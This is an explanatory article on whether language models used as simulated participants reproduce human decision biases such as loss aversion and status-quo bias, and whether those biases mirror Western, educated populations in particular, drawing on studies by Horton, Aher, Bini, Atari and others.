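# Whose decision biases language models reproduce when they simulate human choosers

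## Choice experiments, simulated choosers and the question of which humans

Behavioural economics is the study of how people's choices depart from those predicted by a standard model of rational decision. Much of its evidence comes from short experiments in which people accept or refuse gambles, trade small objects or divide money with a stranger. Since the early 2020s, researchers have run the same experiments on large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, and have often found human-looking biases. Some researchers now use the models' answers to pilot a study before paying human participants. But a bias that looks human may be common in one population and weak in another.

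### A coin toss and the number λ

An experimenter offers to toss a fair coin. The participant wins $6 on tails and loses $5 on heads, or can refuse and get nothing. The toss is worth 50 cents on average, so anyone who cares only about average winnings should take it. Many people refuse. The usual explanation is loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain. At λ = 1, gains and losses weigh the same. At λ = 2, a person needs a chance of winning at least $10 to accept an equal chance of losing $5.

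A single refusal shows only that λ is above 6/5, so experimenters offer a series of tosses. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, used six, each with a win of $6 and with losses rising from $2 to $7. Suppose a participant accepts the tosses that lose $2, $3 and $4 and refuses the rest. The loss that exactly cancels a $6 gain then lies somewhere between $4 and $5. Yechiam and Tarabeih divide the gain by the smallest refused loss, divide it again by the largest accepted loss, and take the mean:

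λ = (6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35

They applied this rule to the answers of two language models. *Individual-level loss aversion in riskless and risky choices* (Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that offered the same six tosses, in euros, to 360 customers of a German car manufacturer. Like the imaginary participant, the median customer accepted losses up to €4. Gächter and colleagues divide the €6 win by €4.50, the midpoint between the last loss accepted and the first refused, to get a λ of 1.33. About 71 per cent of the customers with consistent answers refused the toss with equal stakes or a more favourable one, which puts their λ above 1. About 17 per cent took every toss, including the one that loses €7.

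The estimate of λ depends on the scoring rule. Some researchers divide only by the smallest refused loss, which gives a λ of 1.2 for the same answers, while dividing only by the largest accepted loss gives 1.5. Comparing a model's λ with a published human λ therefore means little unless both were calculated with the same rule.

Could the refusals be ordinary caution about risk? The standard account of caution gives losses no special role. It assumes that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, along the curve

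u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r)

where r is the risk-aversion coefficient. At r = 0 the curve is a straight line and the person is risk neutral; a higher r means more aversion to risk. With r = 0.5, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth the same as a sure $25, half of its average value. Such caution is a taste and breaks no rule of rational choice. It explains refusals of small tosses badly, though. Gächter and colleagues follow an argument of the economist Matthew Rabin: a curve bent enough to make someone refuse a bet over a few euros would imply absurd caution once the stakes were large.

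Loss aversion is the better explanation, then, but its size is in dispute, partly because estimates can depend on the list of tosses. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, gave the euro tosses to 400 online participants. The average λ was 1.59 when the losses rose step by step and 1.32 when the same tosses came in random order. When they kept the random order but centred the losses on the gain, so that as many tosses were unfavourable as favourable, loss aversion for small amounts disappeared. It reappeared weakly at losses of about $40 (λ = 1.16) and more clearly at $100 (λ = 1.54). Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, had already produced loss aversion, neutrality and the reverse of loss aversion by changing the range of gains and losses that people saw.

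In a common version of the loss aversion task, the win is $100 and the possible losses are $10, $25, $50 and $100. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that a person who answered at random would get an average λ of 3.47, because most of the items favour accepting and any stray refusal counts as loss aversion. A language model that answered at random would therefore also look very loss averse.

There is also no agreed human value of λ, the loss-aversion coefficient, to compare a model with. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite three meta-analyses. The average λ is 1.96 across 150 studies in one and 1.31 across 17 studies in another. In the third, Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed the 150-study data and found a λ of only 1.07 where gains and losses are equal in size and come in no particular order.

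### Other choice anomalies

A choice anomaly is a regular departure from a standard model of rational choice. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) adds that a result qualifies if economists can fit it into the standard theory only by making implausible assumptions.

Their best-known case is the endowment effect, the tendency to ask much more for an object than one would pay to get it. They gave coffee mugs to some students at Simon Fraser University in Canada and asked what price they would sell for. Other students had no mug and chose between a mug and the money at each price. Both groups were deciding between a mug and cash, yet the median owner wanted $7.12 and the median chooser $3.12.

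Status-quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place. Kahneman and colleagues describe a survey in which Californian electricity customers ranked six combinations of reliability and price. Sixty per cent of customers with reliable service ranked their existing arrangement first, as did 58 per cent of those with frequent cuts. Fewer than 6 per cent of either group preferred the other group's arrangement. Loss aversion can explain both these results and those with the mugs, since people count giving something up as a loss and give it more weight than what they get in exchange.

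In gain-loss framing, two descriptions of the same options lead to different choices. An experiment in *Loss aversion, the endowment effect, and gain-loss framing shape preferences* used facts in place of money. Some participants chose between learning three facts for sure and an even chance of learning six or none. Others heard that three facts were already theirs, then chose between keeping them and an even chance of losing them or gaining three more. The possible results were the same for both groups, but people took the gamble less often, 44 per cent of the time, when the wording made one result a loss.

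Present-biased discounting concerns waiting. Almost everyone values a later reward less than an immediate one, which is only impatience. The anomaly is that the impatience is strongest for delays that start now. A common formula for it is hyperbolic,

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D the delay, V the value today and k the discount rate. Take k = 0.25 per month. A reward of $120 in a month is worth 120/1.25 = $96 today, so the person prefers $100 at once. Push both rewards a year further off and their values become $25 for the $100 and about $28 for the $120, and the same person now prefers to wait. Someone who discounted by a fixed proportion each month would never switch.

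In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, say $10, and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, but many people turn low offers down. This is an anomaly under a model of choice based on narrow self-interest, but not under one that allows for a dislike of unfair treatment, because a responder who dislikes it enough to give up money to refuse it is behaving consistently.

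### How a language model becomes a participant

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) identifies two routes by which human choices enter that text: ordinary writing, in which people haggle, review purchases and explain their decisions, and social science, which includes descriptions of the mug experiment and its results. Both are selective because journal editors choose what to print, people choose what to tell, and developers choose which texts to keep. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give the sort of answer that people rate highly.

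To simulate a chooser with a language model, a researcher puts the choice task into a prompt and records the answer. If the prompt names no person, country or culture, the model gives its default answers. A persona prompt describes someone and asks the model to answer as that person. Horton and colleagues tried this with a survey question from 1986, in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82 per cent of the human respondents had called the rise unfair or very unfair. The researchers gave the question to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with six political descriptions, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", and four different price rises. They collected 100 answers to each combination, 2,400 in all. The left-wing personas mostly objected to the rises, and the right-wing ones were more tolerant.

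Repeated answers differ because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and the researcher controls the draw with a setting called temperature. At 1 the draw follows the probabilities as they are, below 1 it favours likelier tokens more strongly, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 80 per cent, it accepts the toss in about 80 runs out of 100 at a temperature of 1, and in about 88 at 0.7, the setting that Yechiam and Tarabeih used. The spread of answers from run to run therefore depends partly on the temperature the researcher chose, whereas the spread between people reflects real differences of taste.

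Each run also starts afresh, with no memory of the last. Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore treat each session as a separate agent, comparable to a participant in an experiment, and run 100 per condition. But all hundred sessions come from one network with one training history. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on method in psychology, grants that the runs may be independent draws from that model's distribution of answers. They are a fair sample of how this model responds to this prompt, but an analysis that counts them as a hundred people overstates its precision. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies a different kind of model behaviour, estimates the error: the standard error shrinks by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of repeats, so a hundred repeats would make it look about ten times too small.

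Repeated runs often barely differ. In about half of the combinations of persona and price that Horton and colleagues tried, GPT-4 gave the same answer in all 100 runs at a temperature of 1, so more runs would not have added variety. Using different personas, wordings and models does add variety, but then the researcher is choosing the population. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, Cummins (2025) warns that such samples depend on many decisions of this kind, and that social scientists have paid too little attention to those decisions.

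### Two kinds of preference model

Simulated choosers matter beyond the laboratory because developers also build preference models, which they train to predict or score what people prefer. The term "preference model" covers two different things.

Developers use reward models in the post-training of assistants. People, or sometimes other language models, compare two outputs and pick the better one. The reward model learns from these choices to score each output. Usually, the chance of A being picked over B is modelled as 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are their scores, so an output that scores one point higher has a 73 per cent chance of being picked. Training on these scores makes the assistant more likely to produce whatever scores well.

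A model of human choice learns from experimental data to predict what a participant will choose. The main example in Liang (2025), *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, is a system that predicts from a lottery's prizes and probabilities the sure payment that a person would find equally good. An economist might fit the curve whose only parameter is r. A neural network starts without such a formula and can pick up regularities that the economist never thought of. Liang reports that established economic models predicted nearly as well as the flexible methods on several sets of simple lotteries. Both kinds of model are fitted to the choices of the people in the data, including any anomalies in those choices.

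### WEIRD samples and four answers

The human figures above came from students in British Columbia, car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, electricity customers in California, and online workers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Australia and Canada. The snow-shovel respondents lived in Toronto and Vancouver. Researchers call such samples WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). Behavioural scientists have drawn most of their participants from WEIRD societies, very often undergraduates, and have presented the results as findings about people in general. Those findings may not hold for the rest of humanity. A language model could acquire the same slant both from the experiments described in its training text and from the rest of that text, since people who write in public are also a selected group.

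Horton and colleagues are not very worried about this. They argue that economists' questions place few demands on a sample, since demand curves slope downwards because people everywhere pursue goals, not just in the West. The argument is persuasive for demand curves but weaker for a quantity like λ, which changes when an experimenter reorders a list, and experimenters have found that the size of some anomalies differs between countries. Even among one company's customers, Gächter and colleagues found that loss aversion rose with age, income and wealth and fell with education. Zeif and Yechiam found no link with age or education in their online sample, so it isn't clear whether a sample of young, educated people would raise or lower estimates of loss aversion.

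Researchers have given, or their results imply, four answers to the question of whose biases the models reproduce. The biases may be those of people in general, learned from so much human writing that a model can stand in for human choosers generally. They may be those of Western, educated people, who wrote a large share of the text and supplied most of the experimental data. They may come from the published literature on bias, so that a model shows loss aversion because it was trained on papers reporting that people do. Or they may be a product of training and prompting that matches no human population, though it resembles human choice in some tasks but not in others.

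## The view that models can stand in for human choosers in general

Economists often reason about an imaginary person, *Homo economicus*, who has consistent preferences and acts on them without error. They give him an income and a set of prices and work out what he would do. In 2023 the economist John Horton proposed a counterpart called *Homo silicus*, and he has since revised the proposal with Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning. A researcher describes the income, prices and preferences in a prompt and uses a language model's answer instead of calculating one. Horton and colleagues argue that economists can learn about people this way because language models are implicit computational models of humans, meaning that training has left in them a usable model of human behaviour that nobody wrote down.

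### Why a text predictor might choose like a person

The argument starts from the ordinary writing in the training text, which records a great deal of human behaviour. One example from Horton and colleagues is a line in the Book of Proverbs about a buyer who runs down the goods and then boasts about the purchase. A reader can learn from it that buyers are not always frank, without reading research on bargaining. Online shops, reviews and negotiations have added three decades of similar material, so a model could learn how people weigh price against effort or fairness without relying on any experiment.

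The training method matters too. In pretraining, the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that in passages of a certain kind 70 writers in 100 refuse an offer and 30 accept it. A model that gives refusal a probability of 70 per cent pays an average penalty of

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61

while one that gives it 90 per cent pays 0.76. No other forecast beats 70 per cent. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for matching the proportions in the text, minority answers included.

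This is a good reason to expect some resemblance to human choice. But the proportions come from a selected body of text, and post-training then changes the probabilities, so an assistant may no longer give 70 per cent. Horton and colleagues base most of their argument on how models perform in experiments.

### Results from *Homo silicus*

Horton and colleagues say they "recapitulate" well-known experiments rather than "replicate" them, because a simulation is not a direct copy of the original. They take the human result as known and examine where the simulation matches it and where it differs. Their first draft used versions of GPT-3. The revised draft uses later models, most of which are now old too.

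In the snow-shovel survey, the left-wing personas always rated the original rise to $20 as unfair, and larger rises got harsher ratings. The left-right pattern mostly held when the survey was translated into ten languages with different goods and shops, although "liberal" personas in the translated version were more tolerant of price rises than moderates. Very little of this can be compared with human answers, such as how libertarians would rate a rise to $100, because the human survey gave only one price and the respondents' politics are unknown.

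Dictator games, in which one player decides alone how to divide money with another, were a harder test. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published the human results in 2002, and their paper is almost certainly in the training data. Even so, the default answers of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek were quite unlike the human ones. Llama leaned towards the selfish option and the other three towards the larger total. People were more divided than the models. In one game, 52 per cent of them chose 400 for each player over an uneven split with a larger total.

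Horton and colleagues then tried mixing personas. They told each model to care only about the total, only about fairness or only about its own payoff, and recorded how often each persona chose the first option in each of six games. Call the resulting lists of answers v_E, v_I and v_S, and the human list v_H. The best mixture has the weights that minimise

‖w_E v_E + w_I v_I + w_S v_S − v_H‖²

where the weights add up to 1 and none is negative. For GPT-4o it was 37 per cent efficient, 10 per cent fair and 53 per cent selfish. In a new set of two-stage games, mixtures of this kind cut the mean squared error against human answers from 0.182 to 0.094. The square roots of those figures give a typical miss of about 43 percentage points before and 31 after. That is a real improvement, but 31 points is still a large miss. The weights also come from human participants. After calibration the model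 stands in for the people who supplied the data, which is a narrower claim than standing in for people in general.

Status-quo bias was easier to reproduce. In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, and people favoured whichever division the question described as the current one. Horton and colleagues gave the task to five models with 24 personas, presenting each of four possible divisions in turn as the current budget. All five models favoured the current division, but by very different amounts. If the four divisions were otherwise equally attractive, each would get 25 per cent of the choices when none was labelled as current. The published estimates imply that labelling one as current raises its share to about 46 per cent for GPT-4 but only 31 per cent for GPT-4o. These two OpenAI models can't both match the size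 of the human bias, and we can't tell which is closer because the comparison with people covers only the direction of the effect.

The best evidence that models learn from human behaviour at large, and not just from famous papers, comes from a task that the economist Ryan Oprea gave to human participants. He showed them 100 closed boxes, some holding $25 and the rest empty, and asked what sure amount of money they would value as much as a payout from the boxes. In one condition, the payout was the contents of a single box drawn at random. In the other, it was the average of all 100, so ten full boxes meant exactly $2.50 with no risk. In both conditions, people overvalued the payout when few boxes were full and undervalued it when most were. Economists had usually attributed this pattern to attitudes to risk, but those cannot explain it in the condition without risk. Oprea's explanation is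 that people fall back on rough rules when a problem is complex.

Horton and colleagues repeated the task with five models, using personas who were "very bad at math", average at it or geniuses. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku showed pronounced versions of the human pattern. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek more often gave the exact average, and they showed the pattern most clearly when the prompt said they were bad at maths. Oprea's no-risk condition was new in 2024, and a literature search turned up no firm finding about mathematical ability that the models could have copied. Horton and colleagues plausibly suggest that the models learned the link between weak maths and the pattern from many examples of people struggling with such problems. However, the stronger models mostly did not show the pattern by default, and the researcher had to know which persona would bring it out.

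### Ten thousand pairs of names

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) made another early version of the case in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. In their "Turing Experiment", a machine has to reproduce the results of a whole sample of participants, rather than try to pass for one person as in Alan Turing's imitation game.

For the ultimatum game, Aher and colleagues wrote short scenarios in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. They took 500 surnames from US census data, 100 from each of five racial groups, added "Mr." or "Ms." and formed 10,000 pairs, each with eleven offers from $0 to $10. They read off the probabilities that the model gave to "accept" and "reject", rather than sampling answers, and rescaled them to add up to 1. If a model gives 0.57 to "accept" and 0.38 to "reject", the acceptance rate is 0.57/0.95, or 60 per cent. The sum,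 here 0.95, measures how consistently the model gives the kind of answer the prompt calls for. They adjusted their wording until the sum was close to 1 and only then looked at the results, so that they could not pick the wording that gave the result they wanted.

Only the largest of the five models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, answered much as people do. It accepted nearly all offers of half or more and few offers of $1 or nothing. The two smallest models accepted almost everything, and another refused almost everything. Answers also varied with the players' names. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60 per cent of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20 per cent of the time. Human experiments on gender have given mixed results, so the model may have learned a real regularity or a stereotype.

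Larger models did not always behave more like people. Aher and colleagues also put general-knowledge questions to their simulated participants. People's guesses on such questions vary widely, but with newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave exactly correct answers even for obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium (660 °C). Aher and colleagues call this a hyper-accuracy distortion and suspect that it comes from post-training that makes models more truthful. Those models are now outdated, but later researchers have taken up the question the distortion raised, which is whether progress makes simulated choosers more human or more correct.

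### Newer and larger models

Whether models can stand in for human choosers seems to depend on the kind of question. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put sixteen classic questions to twelve models. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk and waiting, and ten concerned beliefs, such as judgements of probability. The models included a large recent model, a smaller version and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The researchers asked every question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5.

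In one preference question, a participant who has just received $1,000 chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing more. Most people take the sure $500. In the second part, the participant has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people now gamble, even though both choices are between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Bini and colleagues classified taking the sure option both times as rational, taking the sure option first and then gambling as human-like, and any other response as "other".

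The four large recent models gave human-like answers to the preference questions at these rates:

| Anomaly | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution over gains, gambling over losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Distorted weighting of probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow framing (judging a choice in isolation) | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
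| Ambiguity aversion (dislike of unknown odds) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present-biased discounting | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Across the families, these large recent models gave human-like answers to preference questions about 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors and rational answers about 23 points less often. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, and Claude 3 Opus did so for four. The large models also gave rational answers 33 points less often than their smaller versions and human-like answers 22 points more often, though the latter difference was not statistically significant.

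Six questions provide only weak evidence of a trend. A model tends to answer a question the same way nearly every time, so a rise of 27 points amounts to different answers to one or two questions. The models also differ in which anomalies they show. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer every time on loss aversion, the best-known anomaly.

On beliefs the trend ran the other way. The large recent models were about 41 points more likely than their predecessors to give the rational answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. A forecasting task gave a similar result. The models saw a series in which each value was

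x_t = μ + ρx_(t−1) + ε_t

where ε is random noise and ρ measures how strongly each value carries over into the next. Smaller models, like people in an earlier experiment, made forecasts that implied too high a ρ. Larger models came close to the true ρ when forecasting one step ahead, though not five steps ahead.

Bini and colleagues also ran an investment task, which they read as support for the trend in preferences. The models looked at charts of 1,000 stocks and decided how much to invest in each. Human investors in an earlier study had put more money into stocks whose eye-catching days were good ones. The smaller models tended to do the opposite. The larger models came closer to the human pattern, but the reported coefficients for the large GPT and Gemini models still add up to a slight tendency in the opposite direction, so those models did not reproduce the human bias.

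Bini and colleagues conjecture that models' preferences and beliefs diverge because post-training on human ratings pulls preferences towards human ones, while more data and computing power help a model find the correct answer where there is one. They did not test either idea. If the split is real, it makes models less suitable as general stand-ins for people, because everyday choices involve both preferences and beliefs. Someone deciding whether to insure a phone estimates the chance of breaking it and also considers how bad the loss would feel. A simulated chooser with human preferences and a statistician's grasp of probability would mispredict such decisions, and separate tests of preferences and beliefs would not reveal the error.

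Prompts changed these results only a little, with one exception. Telling the models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4 points. But when Bini and colleagues added a summary of the classic 1979 paper on human errors in risky choice and told the models to avoid those errors, the share of rational answers to the three questions closest to that paper fell by about 29 points. Describing the biases apparently made the models more biased. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the trend may not have continued in their successors.

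### Matching simulated participants to real ones

*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) uses a newer model, GPT-5. Pilli and Nallur first collected new human results by having 1,100 people talk to a chatbot and make decisions adapted from Samuelson and Zeckhauser. One decision was between a teaching job at a prestigious east coast college with a fair chance of tenure and one at a less prestigious west coast college with a good chance. In the scenario, some participants had offers from both colleges, while others already worked at one of them. Before the decision, the chatbot led either a simple or a demanding conversation, because Pilli and Nallur expected mental effort to strengthen attachment to the status quo.

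Pilli and Nallur then gave systems based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 each participant's demographic details and conversation, and had them make the same decision. They report that the people showed robust biases and that the models reproduced those biases precisely, with notable differences between models. The design has a clear advantage over most earlier work because people and models faced the same task in the same conversation. But it also helped the models a lot, since each prompt included a real person's details and words, and the simulated population therefore came from the experiment itself. Good results on these 1,100 known people are weak evidence of how a model would do for people it has been told nothing about.

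### Which people "human-like" refers to

The human results behind these comparisons come from the following people:

| Simulation | Task | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Horton and colleagues | Snow-shovel price | Residents of Toronto and Vancouver, about half of them women; published 1986 |
| Horton and colleagues | Dictator games | Students in Barcelona and Berkeley; published 2002 |
| Horton and colleagues | Safety budget | Students at Boston University and Harvard; published 1988 |
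| Horton and colleagues | Boxes of money | Participants in Oprea's experiment; published 2024 |
| Aher and colleagues | Ultimatum game | No single sample: common findings from two book chapters of 2014 and 2018 |
| Aher and colleagues | General knowledge | 52 participants; published 2013 |
| Bini and colleagues | Sure and risky amounts | Students and university staff in Israel; published 1979 |
| Pilli and Nallur | Status quo in a chat | 1,100 participants in their own experiment; published 2026 |

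When the table gives a location, it is in Canada, the United States, Spain or Israel, and the participants are mostly students. Bini and colleagues treat the most common answer in the classic papers as the human answer and do not describe the people who gave it.

That way of scoring makes it hard to tell one population from another. Suppose 84 per cent of people in one country take the sure $500 and 55 per cent do in another. The most common answer is the same in both, so a model that always takes the $500 counts as human-like whichever country is the benchmark. Most of the *Homo silicus* experiments show only that models lean in the same direction as people, and this evidence has the same weakness. It fits the idea that models reproduce a bias common to all people, but it fits equally well if the models have learned from one part of humanity and the majority elsewhere leans the same way.

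### A cheap pilot, to be checked on people

People who hold this view reply that nobody should treat a simulation as the final evidence. Horton and colleagues present it as a pilot, with human participants still needed to support claims about people. Their experiments took minutes and cost next to nothing, and a researcher can use such runs to try many versions of a design, see whether wording matters and estimate how many participants to recruit. They compare the simulation to a simple theoretical model, which economists value for the ideas it suggests even though they know it is false in detail.

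One of their own experiments shows why this is useful. They had 43 models act as employers hiring a dishwasher, with and without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The minimum wage raised the hired applicant's hourly pay by $1.31, or by $1.98 when the prompt also mentioned the typical wage for the job. A researcher could learn this in an afternoon and, before paying any participants, think carefully about whether to mention the typical wage.

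Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built software for such trial runs. It turns a published study into a program with one command that shows participants information and another that asks them a question. Ordinary code assigns participants to conditions and calculates the results. Twelve social scientists tried it, each with a study they knew well. The software took 10 to 30 minutes to reconstruct a study, and the researcher then spent about 20 minutes checking it. Across the twelve studies, it flagged 98 details that were missing, unclear or otherwise needed a decision. All twelve researchers wanted to use it before collecting human data, but they stressed that simulated results cannot replace that data, and Liu and colleagues agree. The trial tested whether researchers could use the tool, not whether the simulated participants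 answered like people.

For finding a confusing instruction or a fault in the analysis, the pilot-study defence is sound, because those jobs don't require answers that match any population. It is weaker for deciding how many people to recruit. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs roughly

n = 16σ²/δ²

participants in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. If the simulated difference is twice the human one, the researcher will recruit only a quarter of the people needed. The same happens if simulated answers vary half as much as human answers do.

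Checking simulated results on people also catches only false positives. If a simulated pilot suggests an anomaly that people do not have, the human study will reveal the mistake at the cost of some money. But if an anomaly is strong among, say, farmers in rural India and absent from the simulation, the researcher may drop the idea and never test it on them. And if American students confirm a simulated result, the researcher still does not know whether it holds for anyone else.

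## The view that models reproduce Western, educated people

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared a model's answers with those of people in 65 nations and found them much closer to Americans' answers than to Ethiopians'. They criticize AI researchers and social scientists for calling models "human-like" as though all humans answered alike, and cite John Horton's description of models as implicit computational models of humans as an example. They argue that models have picked up a Western psychology from text written mostly by Western people. Later researchers often cite the paper for the claim that models are WEIRD, but it contains no experiment on choice anomalies.

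### One model and 65 nations

The World Values Survey asks adults around the world about topics such as religion, trust, family and politics. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, mostly through interviews in people's homes, with a representative sample of adults in each nation. Atari and colleagues used the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They put the same questions to an OpenAI model, which they call simply GPT, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question to make the model's sample about as large as a country's. After cleaning the data, they had 262 variables for comparing GPT with people.

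In the first analysis, answers from the United States and Uruguay were closest to GPT's, followed by those from a group of eight mostly English-speaking and northern European places, including Canada, New Zealand, Great Britain and the Netherlands. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

The main analysis has two steps. For each nation c, Atari and colleagues correlated the nation's average answers with GPT's average answers across all the variables. The result, s_c, is high if GPT scores high where people in that nation score high and low where they score low. They then correlated s_c with d_c, an existing measure of the nation's cultural distance from the United States, which they had for 49 nations:

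r = corr(s_c, d_c) = −.70

The further a nation was culturally from the United States, the less GPT resembled its people. The correlation was −.70, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (r² = .49). A rank correlation gave almost the same figure, and the relationship held after adjusting for the fact that neighbouring countries tend to be alike.

Economic development predicted the resemblance even better. Its correlation with s_c was .85, whether development was measured by income per person or by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, life expectancy and schooling. Rich countries and Western countries are largely the same ones, so we can't tell from these figures which of the WEIRD traits matters most. GPT was also not close to the WEIRD populations it most resembled. When Atari and colleagues reduced the answers to a smaller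 set of underlying dimensions, GPT was an outlier on two of them, and they describe it as an outlier among human populations, with WEIRD populations as its nearest neighbours.

### Thinking style and the average person

Atari and colleagues added two tasks from cultural psychology. In the triad task, people see three items, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and say which two are most closely related. Psychologists call it analytic thinking when people pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, and holistic thinking when they pair hair with shampoo because people use one on the other. WEIRD people lean towards analytic thinking. Atari and colleagues gave GPT 20 triads in each of 1,100 runs and compared the results with those of 31 human populations. GPT came closest to people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This comparison is less secure than the survey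 because nearly all the human data came from a website, and people who take psychology tests online may differ from the rest of their country.

The result may also depend on the language of the prompt. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that GPT's answers were more holistic in Chinese than in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute that finding. A later experiment, reported in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), gave mixed results. Models prompted in Chinese produced landscapes with more objects (10.7 on average, against 8.9 in English), which fits a holistic style, but when they interpreted a scene, the effect of language contradicted the prediction.

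In the other task, on self-description, Atari and colleagues asked GPT how an average person might complete ten sentences beginning "I am". It mostly gave personal traits, as WEIRD people tend to do, whereas people elsewhere more often name social roles and family ties. Because the prompt asked about an average person, the answers show how GPT represents one. A researcher who simulates participants by asking a model for a typical participant's answer relies on this kind of representation.

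The abstract of *Which Humans?* presents the figure of −.70 as a result about performance on "cognitive psychological tasks", but Atari and colleagues calculate it from the survey answers, not from the triad task or the "I am" task. None of the three measures tests for a choice anomaly, since neither trusting strangers nor pairing hair with beard breaks a rule of rational choice. The paper is good evidence that one model's stated values were closest to those of Western countries, but it doesn't show whether the model's loss aversion or status-quo bias was also Western.

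### Does the training text explain the slant?

Atari and colleagues call their explanation "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". People outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, to use the internet or to write where AI companies can easily collect their text. About 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023, and English makes up a far larger share of the training text than English speakers do of the world's population. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its training text, so if Westerners wrote most of the passages on a subject, the model's most likely answer will be a Western one. A larger model would not necessarily be less biased, since it would learn from the same writers.

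The training data plausibly cause this slant, but Atari and colleagues did not test that and call the data only the most likely cause. Post-training could produce some of the same slant. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) put World Values Survey questions to five models. Asked about a man beating his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never justified", as did 91 per cent of New Zealanders and 23 per cent of people in Tajikistan. Training a model not to condone violence would produce that answer whatever the pretraining text contained, and would move the model's survey answers closer to New Zealand's than to Tajikistan's.

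If training text causes the Western lean, models trained on different text should give different answers. Zhou and colleagues found some sign of this. The answers of BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages, and Qwen, a Chinese model, leaned less Western than those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3. Zhou and colleagues attribute BLOOM's result to its multilingual training, but the five models differ in other ways, including their post-training.

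The models of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did not fit the same pattern. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used a survey that the psychologist Geert Hofstede designed for comparing national cultures. Its 24 questions yield six scores. The score for individualism, for example, is

IDV = 35(m₄ − m₁) + 35(m₉ − m₆) + C

where m₄ is the average answer to question 4, and so on, and C is a constant that puts the results on a scale from 0 to 100. A model's distance from a country is the sum of the six differences between its scores and the country's, ignoring signs. Luther and Brown ran the survey in English and in Simplified Chinese, each time with an American persona, a Chinese persona or none, and collected 20 sets of answers per condition.

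With an English prompt and no persona, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States, or about 11 points per score. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 76.25 points away and OpenAI's GPT-5 was 76.75. Both DeepSeek models stayed nearer to the United States than to China in all six conditions, even when the prompt was in Chinese and asked for a Chinese respondent. GPT-4 was an exception among the American models, as it was nearer to China (127.75 points) than to the United States (191.75) with an English prompt and no persona. GPT-4.1 was the only model to come close to China, at 89.25 points, when the prompt was in Chinese.

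So the developer's country is a poor guide to the slant. That doesn't refute the training-data explanation, because a Chinese company can train on a lot of English text. The survey method also has weaknesses. Luther and Brown compared the models with only two countries, so a model they place near the United States might be even closer to Britain. They also reworded the questions to ask what the average person feels. And they set the constants to fit the range of their own results, so the distances depend partly on which models they included.

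### A Western lean without a precise position

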